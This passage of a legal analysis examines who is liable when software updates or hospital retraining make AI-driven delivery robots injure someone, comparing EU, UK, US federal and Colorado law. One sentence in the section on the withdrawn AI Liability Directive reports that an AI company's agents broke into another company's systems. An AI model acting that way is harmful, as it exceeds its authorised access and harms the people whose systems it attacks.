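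The vendor has some influence over whether a change counts as substantial because it writes the risk assessment. If the assessment covers a wide range of future speeds and tasks, fewer changes will qualify. Recital 39 is looser than the article because it treats a change in functions, compliance with safety requirements or risk profile as enough on its own. A court should follow the article where the two conflict.

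Even the article could be too broad if a court read it literally, because nearly every update that injures someone would then create a new product. For example, an update that accidentally makes robots cut corners changes their performance in a way nobody foresaw and increases the risk. Recital 58 distinguishes substantial modifications from other updates, which suggests that lawmakers intended a narrower meaning.

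For AI systems, the threshold may come from the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that imposes safety requirements on AI according to its risks. Article 3(23) of the Act, as adopted, covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. It need not make the system more dangerous, so an update that broke a robot's record-keeping could qualify even if the robot drove exactly as before.

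Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using it. Changes through continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

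These tests may not apply to the hospital's robots. A navigation model could be high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an outside assessment, but not every delivery robot is such a machine. If the robots are high-risk, the visitor could argue that the hospital is a provider under Article 25 and therefore a manufacturer, because recital 13 of the Directive treats AI Act providers as manufacturers. The hospital could reply that Article 25 makes it a provider only for the purposes of the AI Act, and that a recital can't replace the Directive's own conditions.

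### A hospital that retrains its own robots

In variant C, the hospital has retrained the navigation model, and a robot running it hits the visitor. Under Article 8(2) of the Directive, the hospital counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot outside the original manufacturer's control and then made it available on the market or put it into service. (Assume again that the vendor sold the whole robot.)

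Whether the modification is substantial depends on what the hospital changed. If it trained the model to pass closer to people so that deliveries took less time, the risk probably increased. But if the vendor sells a retraining tool, it may have foreseen such changes in its risk assessment, in which case the modification would not be substantial under the Directive's test.

The requirement that the hospital acted outside the vendor's control is ambiguous. Under Article 4(5)(b), a vendor that can still send updates has control over the robot, so on a literal reading nobody else could ever become the manufacturer of a connected robot, whatever they did to it. The German bill avoids this result with a more sensible test, which is whether the manufacturer agreed to the modification. Supplying a tool for retraining the model would probably count as agreement, but leaving the model files accessible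 would not, since recital 18 requires more than a technical possibility.

The hardest question is whether the hospital "put the robot into service" after retraining it. The hospital didn't make the robot available, because that means supplying it to someone. Article 4(9) defines putting into service as the first use of a product that nobody had previously placed on the market. The vendor placed this robot on the market years ago, so on a literal reading the hospital has done neither and can't become the manufacturer.

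The visitor's lawyer would answer that a substantially modified robot is a new product, so the first delivery after retraining is its first use. Recital 40 supports this, since it treats the modified product as made available or put into service when a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. The hospital's public status would not help it either, because recital 26 includes products made for publicly funded services.

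The hospital could argue that lawmakers expressly covered systems that stay with the same deployer in the AI Act, but not in Article 8(2) of the Directive. The visitor still has the better argument, because recital 40 would have little effect on software changes by owners if an owner counted as a manufacturer only after handing the product to someone else. A contractor that retrained the robots and returned them to the hospital would be easier to classify as a manufacturer, since it arguably supplies the modified robots to a customer.

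The result depends heavily on whether the vendor agreed:

| The hospital's retraining | Vendor's position | Hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| With the vendor's agreement | Liable for the resulting defect | Not liable as a modifier |
| Without agreement, substantial | Can use the later-defect defence | Probably liable as the manufacturer |
| Without agreement, not substantial | Can use the later-defect defence | Probably not liable under the Directive |

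If the vendor agreed to the retraining, it may be liable for a model trained on data it never saw. It therefore has a reason to forbid retraining, or to test each retrained model before approving it. If the vendor did not agree, the visitor could still argue that the original robot was defective, for instance because it accepted any new model without checking that the robot could stop in time.

A small, unapproved change could leave the visitor with only a negligence claim against the hospital. To avoid this, the visitor could argue that the hospital manufactured the retrained model and put it into service, since software is a product and Article 4(10)(c) counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. Recital 39 weakens this argument, because companies whose work on a product does not amount to a substantial modification should not be liable. In *Neue Produkthaftung*,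 a software developer's guide for small businesses, Januschewsky (2026) expects that purely internal use of AI won't make a company a manufacturer. That seems right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with a chatbot, but the hospital has also changed the software.

If the hospital is the manufacturer, it owes the visitor €31,500 even if it retrained the model carefully, and a sign at the entrance can't limit that liability. It can avoid liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the defect relates to a part of the robot that its modification did not affect, such as the brakes. If both the hospital and the vendor are liable, either can seek recourse from the other under Article 14.

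### Which of the five losses the Directive covers

Under Articles 5 and 6 of the Directive, only people ("natural persons"), not companies or public bodies, can claim for their losses. They can claim for death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, with several exceptions.

| Loss | Amount | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor's injury | €30,000 | Yes | Personal injury |
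| The visitor's own laptop | €1,500 | Yes, unless used only for work | Property of a natural person |
| The door | €8,000 | No | Belongs to the hospital and serves only its work |
| The robot | €40,000 | No | Belongs to the hospital, and is the defective product itself |
| Two days' lost use | €25,000 | No | The hospital's business loss |

The Directive therefore covers €31,500 of the €104,500. For the other €73,000, the hospital has to rely on its contract or on other national law.

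The hospital cannot claim for the door for two separate reasons, because it is not a natural person and because the door is professional property. A self-employed doctor is a natural person but still cannot claim for a door that leads only to the surgery. If the door also leads to the doctor's flat, it is covered, because the Directive excludes only property used *exclusively* for professional purposes. According to the notes to the German bill, it doesn't matter how the owner was using a mixed-use item when the damage occurred.

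The rule for data is stricter. If the visitor uses the laptop for both work and private life, the laptop is covered, but any file on it that the visitor also used for work is not. According to recital 22, lawmakers excluded such files to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Lost family photos are covered, though there may be nothing to compensate if the visitor has a free backup. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) lists claims for lost data among the changes for German consumers.

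Recital 24 rules out pure economic loss as a basis for liability. A self-employed courier who lost a day's income because a stalled robot blocked the hospital's loading bay could therefore not claim under the Directive. Article 6(2) does cover the visitor's lost wages, because it includes all material losses that result from an injury.

A company can still bring the visitor's claim under Article 5(2) if the law or a contract has transferred the claim to it, as may happen when an insurer pays a victim. A hospital that compensated the visitor and took over the claim could seek the €31,500 from the vendor, but it could not add the cost of its own door. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* predicts that easier claim transfers, outside funding for lawsuits and collective actions will increase litigation. These changes matter for updates because one faulty release can injure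 people in many hospitals, and each person's claim may be too small to pursue alone.

### A consumer with another company's software

A consumer can be in a better position than the hospital. Suppose someone buys a household robot for €3,000 and runs another company's navigation software on it. An update to that software sends the robot down the stairs, breaking the owner's wrist and a €600 table and destroying the robot.

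The owner can claim for the wrist and the table. Whether they can also claim for the robot depends on its maker's role in adding the software. Article 6 excludes damage to the defective product. It also excludes damage that a defective component causes to a product if that product's manufacturer added the component or agreed to it. If the robot came with the software, or its maker presents the software as part of it, the owner can't recover the €3,000 for the robot under the Directive. They may have a warranty claim against the seller instead.

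If the owner chose the software without the robot maker's involvement, the defective product is the software, and the robot counts as damaged property. The owner can claim the full €3,000 from the software company, along with the other losses. But the robot's maker will probably have the later-defect defence, which would leave the owner only one company to sue. If the software was free, open-source and developed outside any business, there may be nobody to sue under the Directive.

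A hospital that installed the same software on its own robot could recover nothing under the Directive in either case, so the distinction between a robot and its separately chosen software is useful mainly to consumers.

### Robots already in use

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 kept the 1985 rules for products from before that date, so neither set of rules covered a robot first sold on 9 December. A correction published in May 2026 closed the gap.

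The rules that apply depend on when a robot reached the market, not on when the accident happened. If one robot reached the market in November 2026 and an identical one in January 2027, different rules apply to them, even if both receive the same update on the same night. A robot that reached the market on 8 December 2026 could be subject to the 1985 rules until December 2036.

Suppose the hospital's robots date from 2024 and the vendor sends them a new AI model in March 2027. If the update is a substantial modification, recital 40 treats the modified robots as put into service that month, and the new Directive should apply. Otherwise, the robots themselves remain under the old rules, and the vendor may argue that they were safe when sold.

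Jones Day reads the Directive more broadly, saying that any substantial modification "or update" after the start date may bring an older product under it. The text does not support this for ordinary updates to the robot as a whole. The visitor could better argue that the model is itself a product that first reached the market in March 2027. The vendor would answer that the Directive treats updates as components of an existing product, and that the separate rules on substantial modification would be almost pointless if every update counted as a new product. The visitor's argument is plausible, but the courts will have to decide.

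Until they do, vendors with mixed fleets have a reason to take the same care when releasing a model to old robots as to new ones. They might instead stop updating the old robots to avoid bringing them under the stricter rules. That could leave known faults in place, and a victim could still sue for negligence.

### Restarting the ten-year period

Under Article 17, a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period for claims. Suppose a robot reached the market on 10 January 2027, and in March 2033 the vendor sends a model that lets it pull occupied beds, a use the original risk assessment did not cover. Claims over the modified robot expire in March 2043 instead of January 2037.

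A visitor injured in 2038 would therefore want a court to find the update substantial, while the vendor would call it routine. If the hospital had retrained the robot without permission, the vendor might want the retraining to count as substantial, because the hospital would then be the manufacturer.

Article 17 links the new ten-year period to the modified product rather than to the company that modified it, so a modification could also extend the vendor's liability. If a hospital retrained a nine-year-old robot, a literal reading could give visitors another ten years to sue the vendor over the original brakes. A court would have good reason to apply the new period only to claims against the hospital, since the vendor did not make or approve the modified product.

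Article 16 also requires victims to start proceedings within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. When several companies contribute to a robot, the period may start later for a software vendor whose name is not on the machine.

### National laws at the deadline

Less than four months before the 9 December 2026 deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had put the Directive into national law. Twelve more had draft legislation, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

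Germany has since passed a new law too. Its parliament voted on 8 October, as Hausding (2026) had announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and Januschewsky reports that the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but there was still no government bill by 4 December.

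Baird (2026), writing on the Drug & Device Law blog, expects countries that are late to implement the Directive to largely copy its text. The countries that moved earlier differ in some ways. Finland does not let manufacturers escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, so the vendor's best remaining defence in variant A would be unavailable there. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording to define when proof is too difficult for the victim. Denmark plans to keep a separate rule requiring a distributor to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. The Directive may not permit all of these differences.

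The Directive also has effects outside the EU. Northern Ireland must implement it by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a visitor in Belfast could have a stronger claim than one in Liverpool. Jones Day expects the rules to reach Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway through the European Economic Area.

Victims may be worse off in a country that misses the Directive's deadline, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't disregard that law's clear wording. Austria's current law deducts €500 from claims for property damage. If a robot sold there in January 2027 broke the visitor's laptop before the new law took effect, an Austrian court might award €1,000 instead of €1,500. The visitor could try to recover the difference from the Austrian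 state for missing the deadline, but few people would sue over €500.

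## Other laws that assign responsibility for updated systems

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an injured person claims directly from a manufacturer. The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* instead requires a self-driving vehicle's insurer to pay the victim. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Congress has not passed, would place liability first on the developer, its term for the vendor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, divides fault for discriminatory decisions between vendor and deployer.

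| Law | Who pays the victim first | Who can bear the cost in the end | Who loses if the vendor is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Any liable firm | The liable firms, in shares | Another liable firm, or the victim if there is none |
| British Act of 2018 | The insurer | The vendor, or an owner who missed an update | The insurer |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | The vendor, or the deployer if the vendor is out of reach | The vendor | The deployer |
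| Colorado Act | Vendor and deployer, each for its own share | The same | Usually the victim |

Other laws affect how strong a claim is without deciding who must pay. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates, and US medical device law allows some updates without a new review.

### Britain: the insurer pays and then recovers

Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, the insurer is liable for the resulting damage. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness, or find out which software version the vehicle was running. A vehicle is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, so the rule doesn't cover driver assistance. The rule has been in force since April 2021 and applies only to vehicles that the government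 lists as able to drive themselves safely.

The hospital's delivery robots are not listed motor vehicles, so the visitor could not claim under the Act. But if the hospital also had a self-driving van that caused the same five losses in the car park, the insurer would owe the visitor for the injury and the laptop. It would not owe the hospital for the van, because the Act excludes the vehicle itself, or for the door, because the Act excludes property under the insured person's control. It would also not cover lost use, which is neither injury nor property damage. The insurer would therefore owe the same €31,500 that is recoverable under the Directive, but the visitor would have to prove much less.

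Section 5 then lets the insurer pursue anyone else liable to the victim, and puts that person "under the same liability to the insurer". Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* calls the insurers' position unenviable because they pay the whole claim first and may then face long legal battles with manufacturers and software developers.

The words "same liability" also limit what the insurer can recover. If a faulty overnight update caused the crash, the insurer needs a claim that the victim could have brought against the vendor, in negligence or under Britain's existing product liability rules. The vendor may have a defence to the product claim if the vehicle was safe when sold. If that defence defeats the insurer's claim, the insurer has paid for the vendor's mistake and presumably spreads the cost over everyone's premiums. The Act gets the victim compensated but doesn't settle who is responsible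 for updates. An insurer is still better placed than a single pedestrian to pursue the vendor, because it can compare many crashes and afford experts.

Section 4 makes an exception when an insured person fails to install an update that they know, or ought to know, is "safety-critical", meaning that the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. The policy may then exclude that person's own losses from a resulting accident. The insurer still pays an injured pedestrian in full, but can recover the money from the person who neglected the update, as far as the policy allows.

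For example, suppose a driver ignores a braking update for two months and the car then injures the driver, who loses £10,000, and a pedestrian, who loses £30,000. If the policy contains both terms, the insurer pays the pedestrian £30,000 but can demand it back from the driver, and it pays the driver nothing. The driver could end up £40,000 worse off.

Much then depends on what the message said. A driver who sees "performance improvements" has little reason to think that the car is unsafe. If a vendor marks every release as urgent, drivers learn to ignore the label. The exception may not come up often, though, because the driver has nothing to install if the car updates itself. While the bill was in Parliament, the minister Baroness Sugg said in a letter reported by Pinsent Masons that the exception was for the small number of cases where the insured person has to act.

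Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can legally drive itself only if a company, called its "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how it drives. That company, probably the manufacturer or the software developer, must keep the vehicle safe and lawful for as long as the authorisation lasts, including after updates. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself.

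Under the 2024 Act, the insurer still pays first, rather than the authorised entity. The insurer would still have to prove its claim against the entity, although a record of regulatory breaches could help. The Act became law in May 2024, but ministers have to bring most of it into force in stages. In June 2025 the Department for Transport set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme, and brought forward permits for pilot passenger services to spring 2026.

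### The EU's duty to supply security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, requires vendors to send security updates, whereas the Product Liability Directive only makes them liable for some missing updates. Under Article 13(8) of the Act, a manufacturer must handle security vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. This period must be "at least five years", unless the product's expected life is shorter. The manufacturer must provide security updates promptly and normally for free, and keep each one available for at least ten years.

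Manufacturers must also supply security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. A hospital could then fix a security flaw in its robots without accepting a new navigation model at the same time.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, and must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They cover a robot that reached the market before that date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so a hospital that buys robots in January 2027 cannot count on a statutory support period. Motor vehicles and medical devices have their own rules.

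A breach of the EU Cyber Resilience Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to victims, who have to claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. According to Recital 31 of the Act, if a lack of security updates makes a product unsafe and causes damage, "the liability of the manufacturer could be triggered". Under the Directive, a breach can also lead to a presumption that the product was defective.

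In variant B, this would help the visitor if attackers had been feeding false positions to the robot's sensors and the vendor had sent no fix. It would not help if the robot cornered too tightly, because that is a safety fault rather than a weakness that an attacker exploits, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not require an update for it.

The Act could also help the vendor. If a product installs security updates automatically, the Act requires the manufacturer to let users postpone them temporarily, so a visitor could hardly blame the vendor for including a postpone button.

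A vendor's duties under the two EU laws may also end at different times. Suppose the vendor stops supporting a robot after five years, as the Cyber Resilience Act permits for some products. If the vendor can still send updates in year eight, it still has control under the Product Liability Directive and could be liable for a missing security update, even though it complied with the required support period.

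### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A visitor who sues the hospital rather than the vendor usually has to prove fault under national law. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier, but it has since withdrawn the proposal.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached the relevant duty of care. Courts would also have presumed "the causal link between the fault of the defendant and the output" of the AI system, if the claimant met certain conditions.

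If the hospital had ignored an urgent instruction to install a new model, the visitor would have had to show that this breached a duty meant to prevent such injuries, that the breach probably influenced how the robot moved, and that the movement caused the injury. The visitor would not have had to explain how the old model's processing of camera images led to a bad turn. If the robot was not a high-risk system, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought the link between the breach and the robot's movement was excessively difficult to prove. The hospital could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that the new model took the corner in the same way.

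The proposal was modest, because the visitor would normally still have had to prove fault. But companies could have used it as well as individuals. The hospital might have relied on it when suing the vendor for its own €73,000 loss, to the extent that national law allows recovery of such losses.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a broader liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying everyone would hold the manufacturer liable.

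Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in that Act and needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took a similar position at a summit in Dublin that month. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss also belongs to the centre-right, but Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Voss was among the members who see gaps in the law.

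Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act can prevent some accidents and lead to fines but does not give an injured person damages. Van Sparrentak's charger is not a good example either, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats software that injures someone as it would treat a charger. The case for new rules is stronger for losses that the Directive does not cover. Uuk gives the example of a large AI company whose experiments harm people or European businesses before any product is on the market. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

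For the hospital's robots, a revived directive would mainly change claims by or against the hospital. It would add little to the visitor's claim against the vendor, which is already strong.

### American medical devices and pre-agreed updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and significant changes usually need another review. This is impractical for software that a vendor wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the federal device law, which lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking another review for each one.

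In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The description should specify whether updates will install automatically and whether every hospital will receive the same version. For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company could promise to release only models that detect at least 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed test set. A model that detected 94 per cent, or one that was also designed to detect tumours, would be outside the plan.

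The plan does not determine who pays when an updated device misses a stroke. An injured patient would normally sue under state law, and the manufacturer may argue that federal law overrides, or "preempts", the claim. The federal statute bars states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Whether this blocks a patient's claim depends largely on how the device reached the market.

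- **Premarket approval.** The FDA examines the safety and effectiveness of the riskiest devices in detail. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims over the safety of such a device. Patients can still bring a "parallel" claim, which relies on a state duty that matches a federal requirement the manufacturer violated.
- **Clearance.** Most AI devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed state claims over a device of this kind, since the FDA had compared it with an older device rather than setting safety requirements for it.

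A change plan probably strengthens the manufacturer's defence for an approved device. If the stroke software had gone through premarket approval and the update passed every test in the plan, a claim that the manufacturer should have tested more would seem to add to the federal requirements. If the manufacturer skipped a test, the patient could use the plan to show that it broke a specific federal requirement. For a cleared device, *Lohr* gives the patient a good argument that the claim survives, but the manufacturer could answer that a detailed plan is more like a federal safety requirement than the comparison in that case was. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give that answer.

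If preemption succeeds, the patient may bear the loss, because the law removes the claim against the manufacturer without requiring anyone else to pay. This is much harsher than the British vehicle law. The hospital's delivery robots are unlikely to be medical devices, since they carry medicines but do not diagnose or treat anyone, so preemption would probably not affect claims about them.

### The AI LEAD Act

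Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would define every AI system as a "covered product", whether or not it is part of a physical machine, which would settle whether AI is a product or a service. Under section 101, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defective condition would be strict, so it would apply even if the developer had taken all possible care. The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a vendor could not treat a robot's strange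 new behavior as outside the design.

The bill is less clear about updates. A court would judge whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", which is close to the factory-gate principle. The visitor in variant A could argue that the vendor distributed a new product when it sent the faulty model. That is a good argument because the bill treats software as a product, but the bill does not define distribution. It also has no equivalent of the EU rule on missing updates. If the robot was reasonably safe on the day of sale and became dangerous only because the vendor stopped maintaining it, the visitor might have no claim under the bill.

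Under section 102, a deployer such as a hospital would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the robot or made a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. Changes that only reduce risk do not count. Unlike under the EU Directive, only a deployer can make a substantial modification, so the vendor's own updates never qualify.

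In variant C, retraining would probably change the design, because the bill's definition of design includes training and fine-tuning. The hospital would therefore be liable as a developer if it had retrained the model without permission and in a way the vendor couldn't have expected. If it had used the vendor's own retraining tool, it could argue that the vendor had authorised the change. In variant B, postponing an update does not change the robot and would hardly count as intentional misuse.

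A hospital that had neither modified nor misused the robot could ask to be dismissed from the case if the vendor was solvent and before the court. If the vendor was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could be liable "to the same extent that the developer would have been liable" under section 302. It could then seek to recover any damages it paid and its legal costs from the vendor, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little. Hospitals would therefore have a reason to check a vendor's finances and insurance before buying its robots.

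The definition of a developer is poorly drafted because it includes anyone who "owns" an AI system for their own commercial use. Under a literal reading, a hospital that bought its robots outright would be a developer, and the rules for deployers would not protect it. Under Section 102(c), deployers that license a system are not liable solely because they own or use it, but the section does not mention buyers. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

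The bill also leaves unclear whether the hospital could sue for its own losses. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, and the heading of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer". Yet section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals and to federal and state attorneys general. Under that wording, the hospital would again have to rely on its contract because it is an organisation. Section 201 would help by making contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit the developer's liability to a deployer.

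The bill would leave stronger state protections in place. It would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes this as a potential problem of fairness and due process.

### Other federal drafts

On 19 November 2026, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a planned law for the most advanced AI models. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and describes the proposal as a minimum that states could exceed. It does not mention compensation for victims. If the Act contains no liability rule, the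 visitor would still need a claim under other law.

A company that trains a small navigation model is also unlikely to be a frontier developer. The proposal would be more relevant if the robot ran on a large model that a leading AI laboratory had built and later changed. An incident report about the change could help the visitor prove negligence, if the visitor could obtain it. The sponsors were still writing the bill and asking for comments when they published the outline, so the bill itself may deal with liability.

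Two other drafts deal with liability directly. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Under that duty, a hospital that carelessly postponed an update could be liable along with the vendor.

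Blackburn's draft would override certain state AI rules but let states provide greater protection. A separate draft by Senate negotiators combines a duty of care with a provision that overrides state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If "state AI laws" included ordinary negligence and product liability law, a new federal duty without a right to compensation could leave an injured visitor worse off.

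### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's earlier AI Act. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The law covers automated tools that influence important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A robot's route along a corridor is not such a decision, but a hospital may also use a vendor's software to rank job applicants. Suppose an update introduces a model that ranks older applicants lower, and one of them wins a $100,000 discrimination case against both the vendor and the hospital. Under section 6-1-1707, the court must divide fault between them "based on their relative fault for the violation".

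If the court assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to the vendor for the faulty update and 30 per cent to the hospital for failing to check the results, the applicant would collect $70,000 from the vendor and $30,000 from the hospital. The law does not create joint and several liability, though it leaves any that existing law allows, so the applicant would usually lose the $70,000 if the vendor were bankrupt. The EU Directive puts that risk on other liable firms, and the AI LEAD Act would put it on the hospital.

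Colorado also voids any contract term that makes the vendor or the hospital cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. The vendor couldn't use its contract to make the hospital pay the $70,000, but either party could still buy insurance. The vendor is not liable if the hospital used the software in a way the vendor had not intended, documented, advertised or agreed to.

The law also requires vendors to notify deployers of a "material update", which includes a change to model parameters or default settings that is likely to affect the results materially. Public release notes are enough if the vendor alerts each deployer to them directly. Vendors must keep version identifiers, changelogs and update notices for at least three years, so it should be easier to establish which model ranked an applicant. But the notice only has to arrive "within a reasonable time", so a hospital may learn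 of the new model after the model has started ranking people.

Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice because only the state's attorney general can enforce that duty. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The notice can still affect a private claim indirectly. If a hospital uses the software for an unintended purpose, the vendor may enforce a contract term that makes the hospital cover the vendor's liability, but only if the vendor met its duties to document the software and report updates.

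## Court decisions on whether software is a product or a service

The new EU Directive treats software as a product, and the AI LEAD Act would do the same in the United States. Where no statute classifies software, judges must decide whether it is a product or a service. The leading American decisions concern books, apps and chatbots rather than delivery robots, and many come from trial courts, which do not bind one another. Their reasoning still gives some idea of how a court might classify a navigation model that its vendor keeps changing.

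### What depends on the label

If the corridor accident happened in an American hospital, with the same losses in dollars, the visitor could claim the $31,500 in strict liability if the software was classed as a product. If it was classed as a service, the visitor would usually have to prove carelessness, as in Europe.

The hospital's contract claim depends on a similar distinction, between goods and services. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every state except Louisiana has adopted, governs sales of goods. It implies a warranty that goods from a merchant are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement, it also implies a warranty that the goods are fit for that purpose. The hospital could use either warranty to claim for a robot that can't turn corners safely, and it wouldn't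 have to show that anyone was careless. A service provider usually promises only reasonable care, unless the contract goes further.

Vendors can disclaim these warranties in conspicuous wording and can cap what a business customer recovers. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company blamed faulty software for a bid $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court upheld a licence term that limited the company's recovery to the licence fee. But in *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to apply the contract's cap because the vendor had completely failed to fix the faults in its medical laboratory software.

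Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a vendor's disclaimer does not bar or reduce a valid product claim for injury caused by a new product, including a claim by a visitor.

The hospital usually can't avoid its contract by suing in tort, because most states have an economic loss rule that bars tort claims for damage to the product itself and for the resulting lost income. A group of Colorado buyers lost their product liability claims over Ford's dashboard software under this rule. The hospital might still recover the $8,000 for its door in strict liability, since the door is separate property, though the EU Directive would not allow that claim.

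### Section 19 and the reasons behind it

American judges often start from section 19 of the same Restatement, which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products if they are distributed and used enough like tangible property. Services are not products. Some states rely on the Restatement's predecessor, which gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair but does not define the term.

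It is hard to say whether software is "tangible". In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a contract case, a federal appeals court compared a program on a disk with music on a compact disc. The composition is intangible, but the disc is something people can buy and move. That comparison is less helpful when a vendor sends a model to a robot over Wi-Fi, and it would be odd if the vendor's liability depended on whether it used a network or a memory stick.

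The notes to section 19 suggest borrowing another distinction from contract law, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. Under that distinction, a vendor that sends the same navigation model to 200 hospitals is supplying a product. If it retrains the model for one hospital's corridors, it can argue that the result is custom work and therefore a service. That argument is weaker if the custom model comes inside a mass-produced robot.

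In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court explains why strict liability distinguishes products from services. Strict liability developed because buyers of mass-produced goods no longer dealt with the maker, often had no contract with it, and could rarely prove what had gone wrong in the factory. A service customer usually deals directly with the provider, which shapes the work to the customer's needs.

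A California appeals court treated electricity as a product in *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), after a 7,000-volt surge into a house gave a woman a severe shock. The court thought strict liability would encourage safety and let the utility spread the cost of injuries among its customers. But strict liability applies only to electricity that has passed the customer's meter.

### Information and function

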